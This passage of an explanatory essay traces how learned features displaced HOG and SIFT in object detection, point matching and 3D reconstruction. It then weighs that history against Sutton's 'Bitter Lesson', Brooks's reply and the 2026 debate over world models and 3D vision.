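In both experiments the learned features had an advantage that HOG did not: 1.2 million extra labelled photographs. VOC 2007 has about 5,000 for training, with some 13,000 labelled boxes. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, measured what this was worth by also training R-CNN's network from random weights on VOC alone. They tested every version on VOC 2007 without box correction:

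| Training of the network | 13,000 VOC boxes | 37,000 VOC boxes |
|---|---|---|
| VOC only | 40.7% | 52.3% |
| ImageNet only | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| ImageNet, then VOC | 54.1% | 59.2% |

R-CNN beat the HOG part model by 7 points when trained on VOC 2007 alone, and adding ImageNet raised its score by another 13. About a third of its lead therefore came without extra labels. This division is rough because R-CNN also used different boxes and background examples from the part model, and Krizhevsky's team had developed its network layout on ImageNet. Another detector, DetectorNet, used the same layout and trained only on VOC 2012, but it predicted object outlines directly instead of classifying proposed boxes, and it scored 30.5%, below HOG.

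Only the network had used the ImageNet labels, but HOG has no weights to train, so the labels could have improved only the stages after it. The runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet challenge had used the labels in this way and still finished far behind AlexNet. Learned features have the advantage of benefiting from labels collected for another task, which is different from finding a better formula in the same data. Adding 24,000 VOC boxes also helped, bringing the network trained from random weights within two points of the one that had used ImageNet and the smaller VOC set.

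Experiments of this kind soon became harder to run. In *Fast R-CNN*, Girshick (2015) trained the network to classify boxes and correct their positions in a single stage, so researchers could no longer swap the features and keep a separately trained classifier. His detector reached a mean AP of 66% on VOC 2012, against 62% for R-CNN.

### Matching points between photographs

A dog detector needs features that are similar for all dogs, while matching needs a descriptor that stays the same for one corner of a window across two photographs but differs for the window beside it. In *Descriptor Matching with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fischer, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2014) expected networks to do badly at matching, since a network trained to classify objects can discard fine detail.

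One experiment compared SIFT with two networks, using the same image regions for every method so that only the descriptor changed. One network had been trained on ImageNet's classes. The other had been trained without human labels. The researchers cut 16,000 patches from Flickr photographs, made 150 distorted copies of each, and taught the network to tell which patch a copy came from. The test used 400 image pairs, made by rotating, zooming, blurring or otherwise distorting 16 photographs. The network trained without labels beat SIFT on every type of distortion, and the ImageNet network did so on every type except blur. Their lead over SIFT was about as large as SIFT's lead over raw colour values.

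The network trained without labels did best. Its score was probably inflated because many of the test distortions resembled those in its training, but both networks also beat SIFT on average on an older set of 48 real photographs. SIFT was faster, taking about 3 milliseconds per patch on an ordinary processor, compared with 11 and 38 for the networks.

Later tests were less favourable to learned features. *HPatches* (Balntas, Lenc and colleagues, 2017) found that a simple normalisation could raise designed descriptors to the level of deep ones. It also listed published comparisons that contradicted each other. ORB, a fast designed feature, had beaten SIFT in one paper and lost to it in another.

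The practical test is whether better descriptors produce better 3D models. Structure-from-motion programs match points across many photographs, then work out where each camera stood and where each point lies in space. A final step, *bundle adjustment*, shifts all the cameras and points together until the predicted image positions fit the observed ones as closely as possible. Schönberger, Hardmeier and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative Evaluation of Hand-Crafted and Learned Local Features*, fed seven kinds of descriptor into one such program, COLMAP. All but one of them (LIFT, which finds its own keypoints) used SIFT's keypoints. The table gives the number of photographs that COLMAP managed to place in three large collections:

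| Descriptor | Tower of London (1,576 photos) | Roman Forum (2,364) | Cornell (6,514) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 702 | 1,407 | 4,999 |
| DSP-SIFT (designed) | 755 | 1,583 | 4,946 |
| TFeat (learned) | 714 | 1,450 | 5,428 |
| LIFT (learned) | 715 | 1,434 | 3,798 |
| ConvOpt (learned) | 719 | 1,376 | 1,986 |
| DeepDesc (learned) | 551 | 1,173 | 3,489 |

On pairs of photographs, the learned descriptors had usually found a larger share of the true matches than SIFT. In reconstruction they performed roughly as well as SIFT, but their results varied much more between collections. DSP-SIFT, a designed variant that pools gradients over several patch sizes, performed best overall. For SIFT, the researchers used RootSIFT, an improved version that rescales the descriptor and takes the square root of each entry. They ran it without Lowe's ratio test, however, because that test did not suit the other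 descriptors.

Jin, Mishkin and colleagues (2020), in *Image Matching Across Wide Baselines*, tuned the matching settings separately for each method. They used tourist photographs of 25 landmarks, and their reference camera positions were those COLMAP computed from hundreds or thousands of pictures of each landmark. They then gave each method only two pictures, or between 5 and 25, and scored how accurately it recovered the cameras' relative directions. COLMAP had used SIFT to compute the reference positions, which might have favoured SIFT, but rebuilding one landmark with two learned features, HardNet and R2D2, changed the camera angles by a median of less than 0.1 degrees.

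With up to 8,000 features per picture, RootSIFT came tenth on pairs of pictures and ninth on larger groups. The best method scored 13.1% higher on pairs and 4.9% higher on groups. With only 2,000 features, these margins grew to 31.4% and 26.9%. Learned descriptors had clearly overtaken SIFT by then, but by far less than in tests on isolated patches, where published improvements reached 39-fold. At 8,000 features, the top learned descriptors, SOSNet and HardNet, still used SIFT's keypoints. Settings mattered as much as features. Using a popular library's recommended values for the step that rejects bad matches cut the score by 29.3%.

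### Why SIFT lasted longer in geometry

*From handcrafted to deep local features* (Csurka, Dance and Humenberger, 2018) points out that reconstruction depends on the precise location of features. Suppose two cameras one metre apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, photograph a point 20 metres away. The point appears 1,000 × 1/20 = 50 pixels further left in one picture than in the other. If the program measures 49 pixels instead, it computes a distance of 1,000/49 = 20.4 metres. If it measures 42, an error of 8 pixels, it computes 23.8 metres. The same error matters less in detection, where a box 100 pixels wide and shifted 8 pixels sideways still overlaps the true box by 85%, far above the 50% that VOC required.

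The convolutional features in the part-model experiment lie 16 pixels apart, which is close enough for predicting bounding boxes but too coarse for 3D reconstruction. SIFT locates each keypoint to a fraction of a pixel. Some early networks that chose their own keypoints located them imprecisely. LIFT had the largest position errors in every one of Schönberger's image collections, and Jin and colleagues suspected that poor localisation explained D2-Net's low scores.

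The two tasks also differ in how much a designer can know in advance. Two photographs of the same wall differ mainly in viewpoint, scale and lighting, and Lowe could write formulas that cancel much of this variation. Nobody has a comparable formula for what a poodle and a greyhound have in common. Reconstruction can also succeed with many bad descriptors, because false matches can be detected when they are inconsistent with the camera positions implied by the other matches, as they usually are. If SIFT already provides enough correct matches, more add little, which is consistent with Jin and colleagues' finding that SIFT fell much further behind when they allowed fewer features.

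### SIFT in 2026

SIFT remains in everyday use for reconstruction. COLMAP's documentation page *Feature Extraction and Matching* lists SIFT as the default feature extractor. The default matcher, which is the same in version 4.0.2, compares SIFT descriptors directly and applies a ratio test. Users can instead choose a learned feature, ALIKED, or keep SIFT descriptors and match them with a neural network, LightGlue, which typically finds more correct matches. Rubloff's *COLMAP 4.2.0 Adds Multi-Component Global Mapping and LoMa Learned Matching* reports that version 4.2.0 added another family of learned features and matchers. The *feature-type* page for OpenDroneMap, a program that builds maps from drone photographs, lists five options, all of them designed features, with DSP-SIFT as the default.

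In *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis*, Meza, Oswald and Sattler (2026) compared SIFT with five methods that use learned features, varying the number of features per picture from 128 to 8,192. They checked estimated camera positions against very accurate ground truth in 25 scenes, and measured the quality of new views rendered from the reconstruction in 34 others. They called SIFT "surprisingly competitive", and some of the learned features failed to beat it. The main advantage of learned features was that fewer were needed, which shortened the computation. The scenes had steady lighting and plenty of overlap between pictures, so the results are weak evidence about harder conditions.

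Morizaki and Matsuoka, in *A Comparison of SuperPoint + SuperGlue and SIFT-Based Pipelines for Structure-from-Motion*, found a clearer benefit on a set of 100 images. Their learned system produced more correct matches than COLMAP's default pipeline from fewer than half as many keypoints. It replaced both the features and the matcher, so the gain may come as much from the matcher as from the features.

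VGGT and its successors, a newer kind of network, predict camera positions and 3D structure from a set of photographs in a single pass, without a separate matching step. Meza and colleagues found these networks much faster than classical reconstruction but significantly less accurate. *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) likewise reports that learned methods estimate camera positions far less accurately than traditional ones, but that small position errors do not always spoil the rendered views. *When pose graphs are not enough* (Palanisamy, Sabik and colleagues, 2026) describes VGGT and the similar Depth-Anything-3 as excellent sources of a first estimate, but not yet as accurate as systems that refine the positions afterwards.

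Their own system for drone photographs shows how much the refinement matters. It used learned features and a learned matcher but skipped bundle adjustment across the whole scene, and its 3D models were blurrier than COLMAP's. In the benchmark by Meza and colleagues, the best balance of speed and quality came from estimating the camera positions with a network, matching local features only between pictures taken near each other, and refining the result with bundle adjustment.

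## The bitter lesson: what the history is said to show

The replacement of SIFT and HOG is also cited as evidence for a much broader claim about how AI research makes progress. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods able to exploit growing computing power win in the long run, and by a large margin.

His reasoning starts from the falling price of computation. During a single research project the available computing power hardly changes, so adding knowledge of the domain is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power arrives, and methods that can use it overtake the others. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed twenty years later, with search and self-play.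 In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton drew four observations from this history:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run it plateaus, and even inhibits further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

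Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" covers vision in one short paragraph. He wrote that early methods treated vision as a search for edges or generalised cylinders (simple tube-like solids), or worked "in terms of SIFT features. But today all this is discarded." He said modern networks have little built in beyond convolution and a few invariances, yet perform far better. He gave no figures and did not separate recognition from other uses of SIFT.

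### The four observations and the record

Little of the knowledge that people built into SIFT and HOG was the kind Sutton warned against most strongly, "how we think we think". Lowe borrowed an idea from neurons in the visual cortex and settled the details by experiment. Much of the rest of SIFT is geometry and optics. The HOG detector was also partly learned, since training determined all 3,780 of its weights. AlexNet extended learning to the features, which people had still been designing by hand.

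Systems that used these features won contests for years, so the short-term benefit is easy to confirm. It is harder to confirm that built-in knowledge *always* helps, because few people remember the designed features that failed, and a history of SIFT and HOG doesn't show how many there were.

The plateau is the most testable of the four observations, and Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015) tested it directly in *Do We Need More Training Data?* For 11 PASCAL VOC classes, they collected about ten times as many training photographs as the dataset provided, then trained HOG detectors on increasingly large subsets. Each detector was a set of rigid templates, for example one per viewpoint, and used whichever scored highest. Accuracy levelled off at around ten templates with 100 examples each. It still rose with more data, but so slowly that even motorbikes, the class that improved fastest, would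 have needed about 10¹² examples to reach an average precision of 95%.

The rigid templates, not the HOG features, caused this plateau, which resembles the one Sutton describes. When Zhu and colleagues changed the model and kept HOG, the results improved. On faces, rigid templates reached an AP of 76% with 900 training examples. Templates that shared parts reached 85%, and a part model that could also combine parts in arrangements absent from the training set reached 91% with fewer than 200 faces. By extrapolation, the rigid templates would have needed ten billion faces to match it. The improvement also came from adding human knowledge, since people had marked the facial landmarks in the training pictures and the researchers had specified how the parts connect.

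Part models also plateaued. In *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015), a part model for cars gained only 1% when its training set tripled. A detector that builds a separate template from each training example kept improving until all the same data was used, though it remained less accurate than the part model. When Girshick roughly tripled the training photographs for Fast R-CNN, its mean AP on VOC 2007 rose from 66.9% to 70.0%. The network was still improving at a level of accuracy that no HOG detector had approached, but its gain was also modest for that much more data.

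HOG itself may have limited how accurate detectors could be. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015) describes an experiment in which online workers acted as the classifier. They saw only the HOG features of each window, and the researchers averaged 25 people's judgements. For cars, the workers did no better than a part model. If people are the best available learners, then HOG had discarded something that no classifier could recover. But people have no practice at looking at HOG, so their score is at best a rough guide to the limit. Cars are also an awkward example, because they were the class on which HOG stayed slightly ahead of learned features in the part-model experiment of 2014.

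There is much less evidence that designed features *inhibited* progress. Lowe recommended research on learned features as early as 2004. Girshick helped build the leading part models before he built R-CNN, which reused the box proposals of an older system. Hardware accounts for at least some of the delay. Rieck points out in *The Better Lesson?* that Yann LeCun described convolutional networks in 1989, but that they became practical at scale only when graphics processors made training feasible. Sutton may still be right that time spent on one approach is time lost to the other, but contest results don't show what the entrants would otherwise have worked on.

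AlexNet fits the last observation well. It was a general learning method, it ran on hardware that had recently become cheap, and it won by a wide margin. But it also depended on ImageNet's labels, and labels don't get cheaper as fast as computation does. The claim that "all this is discarded" was too strong in 2019 and still is. It holds for recognition, but COLMAP still uses SIFT by default for 3D reconstruction.

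### Convolution as human design

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the success of convolutional networks is evidence against Sutton's argument, because people designed convolution to handle objects that can appear anywhere in a picture. Making a network learn this as well would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

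Suppose a layer takes a 100 × 100 pixel image and produces one number per pixel. If each output has a separate weight for every pixel, the layer needs 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million weights, while a convolution with a 3 × 3 filter needs nine.

Brooks also argued that human effort had moved elsewhere without shrinking. People now designed architectures and training procedures, collected datasets and encoded what they wanted in the labels. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" not to count this work. He said networks still lacked, for example, colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface's colour under different lighting. One network had mistaken a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

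Sutton had already conceded part of this by saying that convolution and invariances remained. The two disagree mainly about how much a designer should supply. Convolution assumes that nearby pixels are related and that the same filter is useful everywhere, whereas SIFT also fixes the filters, the eight directions and the clipping at 0.2. Sutton's argument implies that the remaining assumptions should become unnecessary too, and a year later researchers began to drop them.

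*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch takes a weighted average of information from all the patches, near or far, with weights that depend on their contents. After training on a very large image collection, vision transformers matched ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time, with a half to a quarter of the computation. Hybrids with a convolutional front end did slightly better on small computing budgets, but the advantage vanished in larger models. This closely follows Sutton's pattern, with convolution now as the built-in knowledge.

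Convolutional networks did better in later comparisons. *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, from 2022, showed that a redesigned convolutional network performed as well as transformers of similar size, or better, after training on a large dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 processor-core hours. Their networks matched the published results of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation, and the best one reached 90.4% on ImageNet. Some of the transformers' early lead had evidently come from better training.

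The picture in 2025 and 2026 is mixed. The largest model in *DINOv3* (2025) is a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights. Its developers also trained smaller networks of both kinds to imitate it, and offered the convolutional ones, called ConvNeXts, for devices with limited computing power. Two of the small networks need almost the same computation for a picture of 512 × 512 pixels:

| | ConvNeXt-Base | ViT-S+ (transformer) |
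|---|---|---|
| Operations per picture | 81 billion | 79 billion |
| Weights | 89 million | 29 million |
| Classification, ImageNet (revised labels) | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| Classification, ObjectNet | 61.3% | 54.6% |
| Labelling every pixel, ADE20k | 46.3 | 48.8 |

The convolutional network is better at naming objects and the transformer at labelling individual pixels, but in medical scans the order is reversed. Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, trained one network of each kind on 2.1 million 3D scans. The convolutional network was best at outlining organs and tumours, averaged over 34 datasets. The transformer ranked highest in classification, though its lead was within the margin of error. HOG and learned features showed no such split in recognition, where learned features did better on nearly every class.

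Transformers also keep some human design. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, sorted the assumptions into three:

| Built-in assumption | Convolutional network | Vision transformer | Transformer on single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine detail combines into coarser levels | Yes | No | No |
| The same weights apply at every location | Yes | Yes | Yes |
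| Neighbouring pixels belong together | Yes | Yes, within patches | No |

To remove the last assumption, Nguyen and colleagues treated every pixel as its own patch and let the network learn from scratch where each one lay. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures, accuracy rose from 83.7% with 2 × 2 patches to 86.4% with single pixels. The obstacle is the amount of computation, because the network compares each element with every other. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 196 patches of the usual size but 50,176 pixels, so using single pixels multiplies the number of comparisons by 256², or about 65,000. They also concluded that a network could not yet do without shared weights and locality at the same time. Brooks had defended shared weights because they let a network treat an object the same way wherever it appears.

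His point about labels has held up less well. Harsy and colleagues got the best results from pre-training networks to fill in hidden parts of scans, which needs no labels. But people still chose the scans and labelled the smaller datasets later used to fine-tune the networks.

### Twenty years of abstracts

In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) examined whether research papers reflect the lesson. They sampled 200 papers per year from 2005 to 2024 from CVPR, the main computer vision conference. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) used each paper's title and abstract to score it from 0 to 10 on five questions, such as how much the work favored learning over engineering and whether it would improve with more computation.

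Scores for learning and scalability rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, but scores for search did not, although search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. The three models agreed moderately well on four of the five questions, with coefficients of 0.57 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. The coefficient was only 0.18 for the fifth question, which asked whether a paper favoured fundamental principles over imitating human cognition.

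Yousefi and Collins also compared the scores with citations. In 2015, each extra point on the combined 50-point scale was associated with about 15% more citations, and the score accounted for 17% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale). That share fell to 2% in 2019 and almost zero in 2021, and was 9% in 2024. They concluded that the lesson had become increasingly important in the field, but these figures fit a temporary peak better.

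Authors choose what to emphasise in an abstract, and that may not be what made their system work. The scoring was also close to circular, because the instructions explained Sutton's thesis to the models and gave hand-crafted features as an example of human engineering and deep learning as an example of generality. A growing share of deep-learning papers would therefore raise the scores whatever the reason for their success. In the worked example, a model gave the paper that introduced the transformer 9 out of 10 for learning over engineering, and cited its new architecture as the reason. Brooks would have counted that architecture as engineering. No human experts checked the ratings. The study is decent evidence that the field changed its methods and vocabulary after 2012, but hardly anyone disputes that.

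### The dispute over 3D

In 2026 Vincent Sitzmann of MIT took the argument to the part of vision where SIFT had survived. He extended Sutton's lesson to the intermediate results that vision programs compute, such as object outlines, tracked points and 3D models. *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026) quotes his prediction that "computer vision as we know it is about to go away". Sitzmann expects world models, which are networks that learn from video to predict how a scene will develop, to turn images into a robot's actions without computing any of these intermediate results.

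Brown University's vision group accepted in *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (25 February 2026) that the lesson had held in vision so far, but denied that it applies to 3D structure. Sitzmann had called 3D a hand-crafted representation. The group replied that depth and shape are physical quantities that a program measures, and that people choose only the format, such as a mesh or a point cloud. Radiologists already treat a CT scan as raw data, although a computer has to reconstruct it from X-ray projections.

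The group added that networks may learn more per example from 3D data. Some networks that generate 3D objects train on fewer than a million of them, while image generators train on billions of pictures. The two kinds of network do different tasks, however, and the group itself notes in its reply that some of the 3D systems it compared had first trained on ordinary images.

The history of HOG suggests caution about the argument from measurement. Brightness gradients are measurable too, but learned features still replaced HOG once networks could learn them from pixels. The fact that a quantity is real doesn't settle whether a program should be made to compute it. In surveying or virtual reality, the 3D model is the product, so something has to compute it. A robot picking up a mug would use the model only as a means, and Sitzmann could turn out to be right about such tasks, though his case is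 still a forecast. Woods reports that Sitzmann himself acknowledges gaps in current world models. They output pixels, which don't control a robot, and they don't retain what is out of view, so a mountain may have changed shape by the time the player turns back to it.

CVPR held a *Workshop on "Bitter Lessons"* on 3 June 2026. One of its four organisers was Svetlana Lazebnik, whose spatial pyramid had been a standard part of the visual-word systems that AlexNet displaced.

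### How far one case can go

Much of the disagreement comes from reading Sutton in two ways. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "soft" reading from a "hard" one. The soft reading is that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, and the hard reading is that scale is all you need.

The history of image recognition supports the soft reading, subject to a question Rogers raises about language models, which is whose knowledge counts. ImageNet's labels are also human knowledge, but they came from people other than the system's designers. AlexNet needed far less knowledge of gradients than its rivals did, but it needed just as many labels.

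The evidence is against the hard reading of the bitter lesson. The runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet competition had the same training photographs as AlexNet, so data alone was not enough. Zhu and colleagues gained more from a better model than from ten times the data. Network size has not been sufficient either. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-weight DINOv3 model, with its weights frozen and a light classifier on top, did worse on every dataset than the best of the much smaller networks fine-tuned for the task.

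Even the soft reading is a generalisation, and one field adds only a little support to it. Computing power, labelled data and training methods all improved in the years before 2012, and AlexNet combined them. Later work that replaced hand-engineered features with learned ones separates some of these causes, but nobody can test how the decade would have gone with fast processors but no ImageNet, or the reverse.

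Sutton also chose his examples after the outcomes were known. By 2019, computation had already prevailed in chess, Go, speech and vision. Estimating how often that happens would require a list of fields drawn up in advance, including those where designed methods were not displaced. Rieck makes the related point that a reviewer in the 1980s could have extrapolated the growth of computing power, but could not have known that graphics processors would arrive and suit neural networks so well.

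The phrase "in the long run" makes the claim even harder to test because it sets no date. COLMAP still uses SIFT, but a defender of the lesson can say that learned features will eventually replace it, and would have been right to say the same of HOG in 2010. 3D reconstruction would be a real test only if someone stated beforehand by what year, and on which measure of accuracy, learned systems should replace the designed parts.
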